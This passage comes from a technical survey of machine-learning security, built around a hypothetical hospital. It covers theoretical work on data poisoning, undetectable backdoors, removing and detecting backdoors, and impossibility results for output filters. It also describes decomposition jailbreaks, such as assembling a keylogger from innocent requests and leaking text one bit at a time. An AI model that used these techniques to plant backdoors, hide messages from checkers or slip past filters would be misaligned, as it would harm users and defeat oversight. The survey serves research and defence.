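One objection that Rando and colleagues discuss is that preventing jailbreaks may be easier than classifying images robustly, because some outputs, such as instructions for making explosives, should never appear in any context. They reply that an attacker can break a harmful request into innocent questions. Another objection is that newer models are visibly harder to attack. They accept that this may generally be true, but say that it concerns typical attacks and that worst-case security has barely improved. Their title is therefore somewhat stronger than their argument. The results from Nasr and colleagues support their claims about evaluation, but aren't independent confirmation,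 because Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote both papers.

They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding work on narrow formal problems, as earlier researchers did with norms. They mention jailbreaks in which the attacker may add only a fixed-length prefix. Researchers would still have to define success, but two groups could at least agree on what the attacker was allowed to do. They don't expect this to be easy, but they think a field that can't solve its carefully limited problems has little hope of solving the broader ones.

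### Borrowing hardness from cryptography

Robustness certificates hold against attackers with unlimited computing power. Encryption with short keys became possible only when cryptographers stopped requiring security against such attackers, so relaxing the same requirement might help with robustness. Adversarial inputs could exist but be too hard for attackers with limited computing power to find.

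In some of the first results, the hard problem obstructs the defender rather than the attacker. *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019) constructs classification tasks for which a robust classifier exists and a simple, non-robust one is easy to learn, but no efficient algorithm can learn a robust one. According to *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019), which extends this work, the result assumes that factoring large numbers is hard.

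In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found a large class of tasks in which hardness can't protect the classifier. Their theorem covers any classifier whose inputs have $n$ statistically independent entries, with the attacker's budget measured as the number of entries changed. If the classifier is wrong on some constant share of inputs, such as 1%, an efficient attacker can make it wrong on almost any input by changing about $\sqrt{n}$ entries. Diochnos and colleagues had already shown that such changes exist, and the new theorem adds that an attacker can find them quickly. The attacker must be able to look up true labels but doesn't need the classifier's parameters. The theorem doesn't cover real photographs or patient records, because their entries aren't independent.

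The same two researchers and their colleagues then found a task in which hardness does help. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) first defines robustness by a game. The challenger trains a classifier and draws a fresh input $x$. The attacker receives $x$, may query the classifier, and wins by producing a nearby $x'$ that the classifier mislabels. The classifier is computationally robust if no efficient attacker wins much more often than a stated base rate.

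Their construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The construction starts with any task that has an accurate but fragile classifier, such as the hospital's, and changes the task so that every record arrives with a signature. The new classifier rejects the record if the signature is wrong, and otherwise gives the old classifier's answer. It is robust against efficient attackers because anyone who alters a blood value now has to forge a signature for the altered record, which no efficient attacker can do. An attacker with unlimited time can try every possible signature, and because signatures are short, replacing one still counts as a small change, so the classifier is as fragile as before against such an attacker.

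The learner in this first version needs the public key, but in the standard setting a learner receives only examples. Garg and colleagues therefore give every record its own pair of keys and attach the public key to the record. The attacker could then try to replace that public key with one whose secret key the attacker knows. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the public key with an error-correcting code, which spreads it over so many entries that switching to any other key would require changing more entries than the attacker is allowed to.

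They also construct a task for classifiers that must always answer. Efficient attackers almost never succeed against their classifier for this task, while unlimited attackers make it err about half the time. Conversely, they prove that if efficient attackers do worse than unlimited ones on a task, and an efficient program can generate the task's inputs, then there must be some problem that is hard to solve on typical cases. Any result like this therefore needs some kind of hardness assumption.

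The construction gives the task the secret key that ordinary classifiers lack. The old classifier inside it is no more robust than before. A hospital could use the simple version today by having its laboratory sign test results, which would stop anyone from altering them later. But a signature doesn't help if the attacker produces the input, as a spammer does. In the version with a key pair for each record, anyone can create a validly signed record from scratch, so the guarantee applies only to attackers who have to stay close to someone else's record. Garg and colleagues say their result shows only that such tasks exist, and leave open whether hardness can help with practical problems such as image classification.

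*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) drops the requirement that the attacker's input stay close to a natural one. The attacker may send any batch of inputs, and the defender may flag suspicious ones. The paper compares two possibilities. In a *transferable attack*, one attacker fools every defender below a certain size, and none of them can tell the batch from a natural one. In an *adversarial defence*, the defender publishes a model and a flagging rule, and every attacker below a certain size either fails to fool the model or noticeably changes how often the rule flags inputs.

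They prove that every classification task that is learnable with the available resources has at least one of the two, if the winning side is allowed roughly the square of its opponents' computing resources. The proof treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game. By a classical theorem, such a game has a value, and each side has a nearly best strategy that mixes only a few programs. If the value favours the attacker, the attacker's mixture is a transferable attack. If it favours the defender, the defender can build a flagging rule from its mixture, partly by checking where the mixture's answer disagrees with the published model's. This works because two different answers to a classification question can't both be correct.

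Unlike the other results, this one covers natural classification tasks as well as artificial ones, but it doesn't determine which of the two possibilities holds for the hospital. It also gives the attacker the computational advantage that cryptography usually gives the defender. Encrypting a message takes almost no time, while breaking the encryption takes longer than anyone can wait. Here, ignoring constants, a defender who can run a trillion operations gets a guarantee only against attackers who can run a million. The guarantee can be weak, too. With one choice of constants from the paper, the defence keeps its error rate to 25% unless the attack changes the share of flagged inputs by at least 0.005 percentage points, a difference that could take hundreds of millions of records to notice.

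Gluch and colleagues also construct a task with a transferable attack that relies on encryption. Each natural input contains a public key, a visible bit and an encryption of the same bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. A model can learn this task perfectly by copying the visible bit. The attacker sends inputs in which the visible bit is random and independent of the encrypted one. Every efficient model is then wrong about half the time, and none can detect the attack, because that would require breaking the encryption.

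When a question can have many valid answers, as most questions to a language model do, a task may have neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence. Gluch and colleagues construct such a task for the case where the stronger side's advantage is slightly less than quadratic. Each valid answer continues a long calculation that nobody can shorten, and encryption can hide how far the calculation has got. The attacker feeds a published model its own encrypted answers until the attacker reaches a question that goes beyond the work done in training. A defender who can keep computing after receiving the question can carry out the missing steps and answer correctly.

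They present this as formal evidence that letting a model compute for longer on each question can make it more robust, as some experiments with reasoning models have found. The evidence is limited because the proof needs several strong cryptographic assumptions and a task designed for the purpose. They also point out that their successful defender doesn't use the trained model when it answers, so it runs a separate calculation rather than giving the model longer to compute.

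## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

Papernot's informal policy also requires a model to solve *only* its task, with no backdoors or other logic from poisoned data. To violate this requirement, an attacker acts before the hospital has a finished model, either by tampering with the training data or by training the model.

### How much bad data a learner can tolerate

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988), Michael Kearns and Ming Li gave an exact model of poisoning. Each time the learner draws a training record, it gets a correctly labelled one from the population with probability $1-\beta$. With probability $\beta$, the attacker instead supplies a record with any contents and label. The attacker knows the true rule, the population and the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power, but can't choose which records to replace.

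Kearns and Li proved that, for all but trivial classes of rules, no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ once

$$\beta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For an error of 10%, the limit is 1/11, or about 9.1%. Suppose 10% of patients have an unusual symptom, and the hospital has narrowed the possible rules down to two. One rule says everyone with the symptom has diabetes, and the other says they are all healthy. The rules agree about all other patients. Of 1,100 training records, 1,000 are honest and 100 come from the attacker. About 100 of the honest records show the symptom, with the right label. The attacker's 100 records all show it with the wrong label. The hospital now has about 100 records supporting each rule, and the data would look the same whichever rule were true. Whichever rule it chooses, it may be wrong about 10% of patients, and collecting more data in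 the same proportions doesn't help.

This limit concerns average error, so it says little about backdoors, whose triggers almost never occur naturally.

### Certifying an answer by a vote

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) gives a guarantee for individual answers. As in PATE, the hospital trains many models on separate groups of records and lets them vote, but here it adds no noise. A fixed rule assigns each record to a group based only on that record's contents, so adding a record never moves the others.

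Suppose the hospital has 250 groups, and for one patient 150 models vote for diabetes, 70 for healthy and 30 for anorexia. One poisoned record can corrupt only the model for its own group. At worst that model switches from "diabetes" to "healthy", which reduces the lead of 80 votes by two. After 39 such switches diabetes still leads by 111 to 109, and a 40th produces a tie. The hospital can therefore certify this answer against 39 inserted records. If the attacker alters existing records, each change can affect two groups, the one the record leaves and the one it joins, so the certificate covers only 19 alterations.

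The same count works for a record that contains a trigger. If the votes above are for a record with the attacker's billing code, and the attacker inserted at most 39 records, the hospital would have given that record the same answer without any poisoning. The hospital doesn't need to know what the trigger is, or whether there is one.

As with certificates against adversarial inputs, a certified prediction may be stable but wrong. Each model also learns from only a small share of the data, which makes it less accurate. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of their test images against more than 500 inserted training images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are harder to learn from small groups of examples.

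### Backdoors planted by the trainer

A partition certificate assumes that the hospital trains its own model, but many organisations would pay a contractor to do it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines what a dishonest contractor might achieve.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* starts its definition from an honest training algorithm, which returns a classifier $h$ with two possible answers. A backdoor consists of two further algorithms. One returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key. The other uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer, so $\tilde h(x') \neq \tilde h(x)$. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can distinguish $\tilde h$ from $h$ with more than a negligible advantage. Goldwasser and Micali required the same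 kind of indistinguishability of ciphertexts.

The definition has two versions, depending on the inspector's access. In *black-box* undetectability, the inspector can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In *white-box* undetectability, the inspector also gets the model's complete description, including its weights.

| | Black-box result | White-box results |
|---|---|---|
| Which training algorithms | Any | Two simple kinds of network with random features |
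| Hardness assumption | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems are hard, or the planted clique problem is |
| Can someone who has seen altered inputs make new ones without the key? | No | Yes |

Nearly all of cryptography requires at least the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and designers of encryption meant to resist quantum computers rely on these problems being hard. The white-box result for *random Fourier features*, a method that passes inputs through randomly chosen waves and trains only the final layer, also assumes that lattice problems are hard. The result for networks with one hidden layer of a more common type assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

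In the white-box results, the contractor runs the prescribed algorithm on the unaltered data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The hospital could therefore check every record and every step of the calculation without finding anything wrong.

### What the impossibility covers

Under the assumptions in the table, no efficient test can inspect a finished model and tell in general whether it contains a backdoor, which would be the obvious way to meet Papernot's demand. A program that reliably recognised the backdoors in random-feature models would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers have tried hard to solve. Like Dalenius's aim for databases, the requirement proved impossible to meet once it was stated exactly.

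Some backdoors may still be detectable despite this result. The white-box theorems cover only two simple kinds of network, and the black-box theorem gives no guarantee against an inspector who reads the weights. Someone who poisons the hospital's archive with a meaningless billing code may leave plenty of evidence.

Suppose somebody invents a training algorithm whose models have no adversarial inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also conclude that a contractor could return a model that looks the same to every efficient inspector, although every input to it has an adversarial version nearby. No efficient test that accepts the algorithm's models could then reliably reject the contractor's.

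They consider several remedies. The contractor could prove that it ran the right algorithm, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers it used, for instance by having the hospital supply them. This suits a contractor who provides only computing power, but is much harder to arrange if the contractor also designs the training. The hospital could also try to disrupt the backdoor by training the model a little further, but any network has an equivalent version of similar size that further training by gradient descent doesn't change at all.

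Randomised smoothing, which combines the model's answers on many noisy copies of an input, is more promising. It removes the effect of any small alteration to the input, whoever built the model, and keeps most of the accuracy if the correct answer changes gradually with the input. It fails if the attacker can make changes much larger than the noise. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) raise a more serious objection in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. A contractor who wants one particular patient misdiagnosed can corrupt the model's answers for that patient's record and everything near it. All the noisy copies then get the wrong answer, but the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

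### Removal without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose removing backdoors without looking for them. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They define removal as successful if the cleaned model is accurate and essentially the same as one drawn from a fixed distribution of clean models, which must not depend on the model the contractor supplied. The contractor's choices, including any backdoor, then have almost no influence on the result. The cleaned model can still give some patients wrong answers, because clean models make mistakes too. The procedure must also take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the hospital could discard the contractor's model and train its own.

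The method comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To find $7 + 5$ without asking for it directly, a user can pick a random number, say 38, and ask for $7 + 38$, which is 45, and $5 - 38$, which is 67 modulo 100. The user then asks for $45 + 67$, which is 12. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum.

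A similar trick works on a model if the true rule has enough structure. For example, if a patient's true risk score is a linear function of the record, the hospital can calculate the score for a suspicious record from the model's scores for other records. The hospital chooses those other records at random, so that each one alone looks like an ordinary patient's. The contractor can't corrupt the scores for many ordinary records without lowering the accuracy that the hospital measures. Smoothing lacks this protection because all its queries are close to the suspicious record.

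Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this works when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. In that case, the procedure cleans one answer at a time. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs, they can produce a whole clean model. Both methods need only the supplied model's outputs and rely on no property of the model that the hospital can't check.

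However, they have to make assumptions about the world, and they show that no method can work for every distribution of data. Rejectron had the same weakness because it required the true rule to belong to a known, simple class. Nobody has shown that the rule for who has diabetes is close to a low-degree polynomial, and if it were, the hospital might not need a large neural network. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

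### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender could also wait until someone uses the backdoor and try to detect it then. Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues defined this task as a game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2024).

1. The attacker chooses a true function $f$ from a known class and a distribution of inputs.
2. The challenger draws a trigger $x^*$ at random from that distribution.
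3. The attacker produces another function $f'$ from the class that differs from $f$ on $x^*$ but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The challenger flips a coin and gives the defender either $f'$ with the trigger or $f$ with a fresh random input.
5. The defender says which it received.

The class is *defendable* if some defender is nearly always right when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The trigger must be random because an attacker who chose it could pick an input on which the defender cannot tell the right answer from the wrong one.

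Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn is also efficiently defendable. Suppose $f'$ differs from $f$ on one record in a million. The defender uses $f'$ to label 10,000 fresh records and trains a new model on them. The chance that the backdoor affected any of these labels is at most 1%, so the new model is almost certainly as good as one trained on labels from $f$. It will therefore probably be right on $x^*$, where $f'$ is wrong, and the disagreement reveals the trigger. However, some defendable classes are not efficiently learnable.

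Christiano and colleagues also prove a negative result for the class of all programs of reasonable size. An attacker can use *indistinguishability obfuscation* to prevent a defender from recognising the trigger, even if the defender can read the whole program and has been given the trigger. This technique rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size a rewritten one came from.

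Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that their assumptions are nearly the reverse of Christiano's. Christiano's attacker chooses the true rule and the population, and the input is then picked at random. In their setting, the attacker chooses only the input. This seems more realistic for the hospital, because a dishonest contractor can pick a patient but can't decide which patients have diabetes. Christiano's defender also gets no correctly labelled records, while some of the removal methods use them.

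### The 2026 results

Three papers from 2026 appear to disagree about how serious the threat is, mostly because they study different attackers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends undetectability to networks with many layers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) implements one of the 2022 results. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that backdoors planted through poisoned labels can't have this kind of protection from detection.

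| Paper | What the attacker controls | What the defender has |
|---|---|---|
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random numbers in the first layer | All the weights |
| Collins and colleagues | The random numbers that define the features | All the weights, and six fixed statistical tests |
| Kaneko | Only the labels that tell training which inputs are triggers | All the weights, and as many labelled examples of triggers as the attacker used |

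Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks that meet three conditions: the first layer compresses the input with random weights that training never changes, the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences very much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. Unlike the 2022 backdoor, theirs lets the trainer change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same. If the network compares photographs, for example, two quite different pictures could count as a match.

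Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but finding one is as hard as solving a lattice problem. A dishonest trainer produces nearly the same distribution of networks but knows a pair. It is therefore hard to say what a requirement that the model "contain no backdoor" would forbid, since the main difference is what the trainer knows.

"Statistically undetectable" here means that even an inspector with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage. If the first layer has $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, the advantage is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. That isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that roughly achieves it by summing the squares of the first layer's weights. Their demonstration on clothing images used 784 inputs and 256 outputs, so $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about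 0.57 and the theorem may guarantee very little at that size. They leave the exact figure to future work.

They also criticise the 2022 result on lattice problems because its definition requires the backdoor to be undetectable but doesn't compare what the key holder can do with what anyone else can do. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn noticed that in this case an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than those the key provides. In the new construction, the key holder's advantage over everyone else grows exponentially with $n/m$. The gap was even larger in small experiments, but at that strength the proof of statistical undetectability no longer applies. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test would detect the backdoor there either.

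The experiments by Collins and colleagues fit the criticism. They planted the backdoor with ordinary scientific Python libraries, and the backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. The real key changed 86.9% of the model's predictions, and at least 99.8% after they adjusted one setting. But a random fake key also changed about 49%. If the fake key altered the input as little as the real key did, an outsider who could see the model's predictions would need only about two tries on average to change one.

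None of the six tests that Collins and colleagues ran distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one. This is weak evidence of undetectability, which requires every efficient test to fail. They also compared two clean models to check that the tests were powerful enough, but that comparison measures false alarms, not whether a test would catch a real backdoor. They acknowledge that they tried no adaptive detector and that nobody has shown their model sizes to be cryptographically hard. Their experiments do show that the attack needs no special software.

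Kaneko's attacker is much weaker. It can convey the rule that determines which inputs are triggers only through the labels of training examples, and those examples must come from the same distribution on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. If poisoning plants the rule, the training procedure has learned it from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. Therefore, if no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, poisoning can't plant it.

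Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. In one version, the trigger depended on the number in a single secret position. The attackers' models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, and both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, although the attackers' models had largely memorised their training examples.

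The proof is sound, but it assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which are the hardest thing to get. A hospital that has never seen the attacker's billing code has none. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply them, and tried an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers. When a trigger required several phrases to appear together, the labels from this method were good enough for up to about eight phrases. With ten phrases, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

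The theorem is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting or removing a backdoor. It doesn't contradict the undetectability results, which assume an attacker who chooses the random numbers or modifies the model directly. A hospital that trains its own model on data from strangers faces an attacker closer to Kaneko's, and can also use partition certificates. A hospital that accepts a finished model from a contractor faces the stronger attacker, and can't rely on inspecting the model.

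## Harmful answers from general-purpose models

The hospital's diagnosis model has three possible answers, and each patient has a true diagnosis even if nobody has a formula for it. Suppose the hospital also puts a chatbot on its website. Patients can ask it anything, and many replies to the same question would be fine, but the hospital wants no reply to be harmful. Whether a reply is harmful depends on what it means, and cryptographers are careful to keep meaning out of their definitions. Villa and colleagues still try to write a cryptographic definition for such systems.

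### Learning, inference and a predicate

The definition covers any system that first learns and then answers. In the learning phase, one algorithm collects data from the world and another uses it to update the model. Both steps repeat over several rounds, so that the definition can treat general training on web text separately from later fine-tuning. In the inference phase, an algorithm takes a prompt, a context and the model, and returns a result. The prompt is the patient's question, and the context is whatever else the system supplies, such as the hospital's standing instructions.

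The requirement is a predicate, $\phi(\text{prompt}, \text{context}, \text{result})$, which is true if the result is correct, useful and harmless. If a user asks "what is my next meeting?" and the model replies that it is the one after the current meeting, the answer is correct but useless, so it fails.

The definition has two requirements. The first, *completeness*, concerns behaviour without an attacker. The challenger trains the model on untampered data, and an efficient program without access to the model picks a prompt and a context. The system is $p$-complete if, for every such program, $\phi$ is true of the result with probability at least $p$.

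*Security* uses the same procedure with an adversary, who always chooses the prompt and wins if $\phi$ is false. Flags determine what else the adversary may do.

| Flag | What the adversary may do |
|---|---|
| see_model | Read the model after a given round of training |
| inject_learn | Replace the training data in a given round |
| inject_infer | Choose the context |
| black_box | Try out prompts and contexts before making a final choice |

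An adversary who controls all the training data could teach the model that elephants can fly and then ask whether they can. A second predicate, $\psi$, is computed from the record of the whole game and excludes trivial wins like this. If the adversary can't change the training data, there are no such wins to exclude. For the other cases, Villa and colleagues state which parts of the record $\psi$ should depend on but don't define it. This leaves a gap, because an attacker who plants a backdoor also teaches the model something and later asks about it, and $\psi$ would have to treat that attack differently from the elephant example.

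The adversary's advantage is its success rate minus the model's ordinary failure rate:

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \Pr[\text{adversary wins}] - (1 - p).$$

If the chatbot fails 2% of the time without an attacker, and an adversary can make it fail 30% of the time, the adversary's advantage is $0.30 - 0.02 = 0.28$. The ordinary failure rate is the baseline, as the 50% chance of guessing correctly is in the chosen-plaintext game. A chatbot that always fails gives every adversary an advantage of zero, so security is useless without completeness.

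The 98% can't be an ordinary test score, though. Completeness has to hold for every efficient program that picks prompts, and such a program could train its own copy of the model and search for questions that the copy gets wrong, then submit them. (Villa and colleagues note that completeness is the security game with only the context flag set.) If such a program made the chatbot fail 25% of the time, $p$ would be at most 0.75, and with $p = 0.75$ the adversary above would have an advantage of only 0.05. To get 0.28, the hospital has to measure the baseline on a stated distribution of ordinary questions, but the definition doesn't include such a distribution.

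### Combining a generator with a checker

The predicate can be a conjunction of simpler ones, such as "useful" and "harmless". Villa and colleagues suggest building a separate part for each. A generator produces a reply, and a checker uses the question and the reply to decide whether to accept the reply. The system returns the reply if the checker accepts it and nothing otherwise.

They prove that if each part is complete and secure for its own predicate, the combination is complete and secure for both. The proof is a reduction. Someone who wants to attack the generator can simulate the checker, and the other way round, so any attack on the whole system becomes an attack on one of its parts. The failure rates add up. If the generator is right with probability $p_g$ and the checker with probability $p_c$, the combination is right with probability at least

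$$p_g + p_c - 1.$$

If a generator is right 98% of the time and a checker is right 97% of the time, the combination is right at least 95% of the time. If attackers can make the generator fail 30% of the time and the checker 10%, the combination fails at most 40% of the time. Villa and colleagues say this bound is useful only when both parts are nearly always right.

Their proof sketch seems to miss a case. Suppose the generator proposes a reply that is useful but harmful, and the checker correctly rejects it. Both parts have worked correctly, but the patient gets an empty reply, which isn't useful, so the combined predicate is false. The hospital could count empty replies as useful, but then a chatbot that never said anything would pass. It could count them as useful only when the question should be refused, but then the generator's predicate would have to include a judgement about harm,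 which was supposed to be the checker's job. The argument does support a weaker claim, that the system rarely *releases* a reply that violates either predicate, which is most of what the hospital wants from a filter.

### A predicate nobody has written

Villa and colleagues concede that neither correctness nor usefulness can be defined algorithmically in a general-purpose system, and that the predicate $\phi$ can't be implemented. In their definition, $\phi$ also depends on who sets the objectives. If a developer wants a model to claim that elephants can fly, the claim satisfies the developer's $\phi$, but users and regulators may want a different predicate.

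Semantic security allows for functions that no computer can evaluate, but a proof covers all of them at once, so nobody has to evaluate one. The composition theorem also holds for every $\phi$, but to apply it, the hospital has to show that its generator and checker are secure for one particular $\phi$. Nobody can run the game until someone writes that predicate, because it determines who wins.

One way to get an exact predicate is to study a much simpler setting. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), an AI gives advice in a game between an attacker and a defender, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and it doesn't know which of them will receive the advice. Advice is helpful if it helps the defender and harmful if it helps the attacker. The paper uses such games because they allow precise definitions, and acknowledges that helpfulness and harmfulness are harder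 to define in more general settings.

### What filters can't detect

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some models can't be made safe by filters of the kind the hospital might add. They treat the model as untrusted. The filter's designers may query the model, but the filter can't use its weights. The filter must also let through nearly all innocent prompts, which rules out blocking everything. These innocent prompts come from a known program with many possible outputs.

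Take any language model and any such source of innocent prompts. Ball and colleagues prove that there is an altered model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, with three properties:

- The altered model treats nearly all innocent prompts exactly as the original did.
- It answers a disguised harmful prompt almost exactly as the original would answer the undisguised one.
- No filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell the disguised prompts from innocent ones.

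The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a chosen amount of time to solve, however many computers work in parallel. If the attacker has help from the model, the result holds for stronger filters under weaker assumptions.

| What the filter examines | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
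| Prompts, when attacker and model share a secret key | All efficient ones | One-way functions |
| Prompts, when the model has a public key | All efficient ones | Public-key encryption |
| Prompts and outputs | All efficient ones, including some slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles |

The last row needs a definition of harm. Ball and colleagues use a *harmfulness oracle*, a function that scores each output, with zero meaning harmless. Neither the model nor the filter can query it. They exclude the case where harm is easy to recognise, because a filter would then be trivial to build. They prove that for any model there is an altered model and an altered oracle such that the altered oracle rates the altered model's outputs as harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's outputs. The altered oracle gives nearly all of the original model's outputs the same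 scores as the original oracle does.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that an aligned system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. Their theorems support a narrower conclusion, that no filtering method works for *every* untrusted model. They accept that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts.

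The hospital has some options under the first row of the table. The disguise hides only the question, so a filter that recognises harmful replies could stop the answer. The hospital could also let the prompt filter run for as long as the model does. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with a trusted filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead of the model. But a program can spend as long checking a reply as the model spent writing it and still be unable to write one.

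The output theorem rules out these options, but only for harm that no efficient program can find in the text. Such harm is conceivable. Ball and colleagues, for example, imagine an AI whose complex business plan cuts costs by subtly recommending that the firm exclude certain clients. But the theorem doesn't cover plainly harmful replies, which are the ones most filters target.

### Villa's reply

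In the proof of the output theorem, the altered model hides a message in its output, and the altered oracle finds the message and rates the output as harmful. Villa and colleagues answer that the altered model isn't complete, because its results violate the predicate, so their composition theorem doesn't apply to it.

This shows that the two theorems are consistent, but it doesn't answer Ball and colleagues. People install a filter because they don't know whether the model meets the requirement, and the reply assumes that it does. The reply also doesn't fit Villa's construction, in which the generator only has to be useful and the checker has to rule out harm. A generator whose replies are useful and secretly harmful can be complete for its own predicate, but the checker then can't be. Given an even mix of the original model's harmless outputs and the altered model's harmful ones, any efficient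 checker would be right only about half the time. The composition theorem is still true, but nobody can build the checker it needs for this predicate.

Villa and colleagues accept part of the result, namely that the checker may have to be about as complex as the generator. But under the output theorem, even a checker that runs for longer than the generator isn't enough.

### Harm spread over several answers

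So far, the predicate has applied to one reply at a time. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov, Papernot and colleagues, 2023) argues that this can't be enough. In one example, a user asks for three things in separate conversations: a sample company email with an attachment to download, a function that records keystrokes in a file, and a function that emails a file to a server. Each reply has ordinary uses, but together they make a program that spies on whoever opens the attachment. A filter that checks one conversation at a time has no reason to block any of the replies.

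Even a filter that allows only two replies, such as "yes" and "no", can let any text leak. The user asks the model to convert the forbidden text to bits and reply "yes" if the first bit is 1, then asks about the second bit in a new conversation, and so on. This works only if the model can follow such instructions and nothing blocks the requests.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the user also has to know how to combine the pieces. A model that supplies the letters of the alphabet hasn't helped anyone write a virus, because only someone who already had the code could put the letters in order. The harm a set of replies does therefore depends on what the user already knew.

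A later paper makes this exact. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure harm by how much an attacker learns. Suppose a malicious question has one forbidden answer, and the attacker's confidence in it rises from $p$ to $p'$ over a series of conversations. The leakage is

$$p' \log\frac{p'}{p}.$$

With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% counts as 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as only 0.02, although both are ninefold. A system meets the requirement if no choice of $k$ questions makes the expected leakage exceed a set limit. If each reply leaks at most $\varepsilon$, then $k$ replies leak at most $k\varepsilon$ plus a term for how the replies depend on one another, which is zero in simple cases. This is much like a privacy budget in differential privacy.

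Limiting leakage can make a model far less useful to honest users. Suppose the hospital allows a total leakage of 1 over 100 questions, or 0.01 per question, and the worst single reply could leak 1. The paper's simplest method returns the model's reply with probability 0.01 and an empty reply otherwise, so honest users lose 99% of the benefit. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on how useful any method that meets the requirement can be, because the same information often serves both good and bad purposes.

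A test of the idea used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, where the forbidden answer is the correct option. With one attacking model, splitting the biology questions into innocent-looking parts leaked 0.95 on average, compared with 0.43 for a common jailbreak method, and set off the safety filter less often. For chemistry the figures were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

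Glukhov and colleagues hope that their definition will do for AI safety what differential privacy did for privacy. Differential privacy doesn't require anyone to identify which facts are sensitive, but Glukhov's definition requires a list of malicious questions, a set of forbidden answers to each, and a range of beliefs that attackers might start with. Multiple-choice questions supply the first two, but for a chatbot someone would have to write them. This is the same problem as Villa's missing predicate.

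### Policies and judges as substitutes

Developers can't wait for the predicate, so they use substitutes. One is a written policy. In constitutional AI, as Villa and colleagues describe it, the developer writes a set of principles, the model criticises and revises its own replies using them, and the developer trains the model further on the revised replies. Another is a trained judge, a model that learns to score replies from examples people have labelled or ranked.

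Suppose the hospital's policy forbids "information that could help someone hurt themselves", and a user asks how much paracetamol is dangerous. A parent whose child has got into the medicine cabinet needs the answer at once, but another user might misuse it. Two careful readers of the policy could disagree about whether the chatbot should reply. The hospital can add a clause about overdoses, but it can't add one for every question patients will ask.

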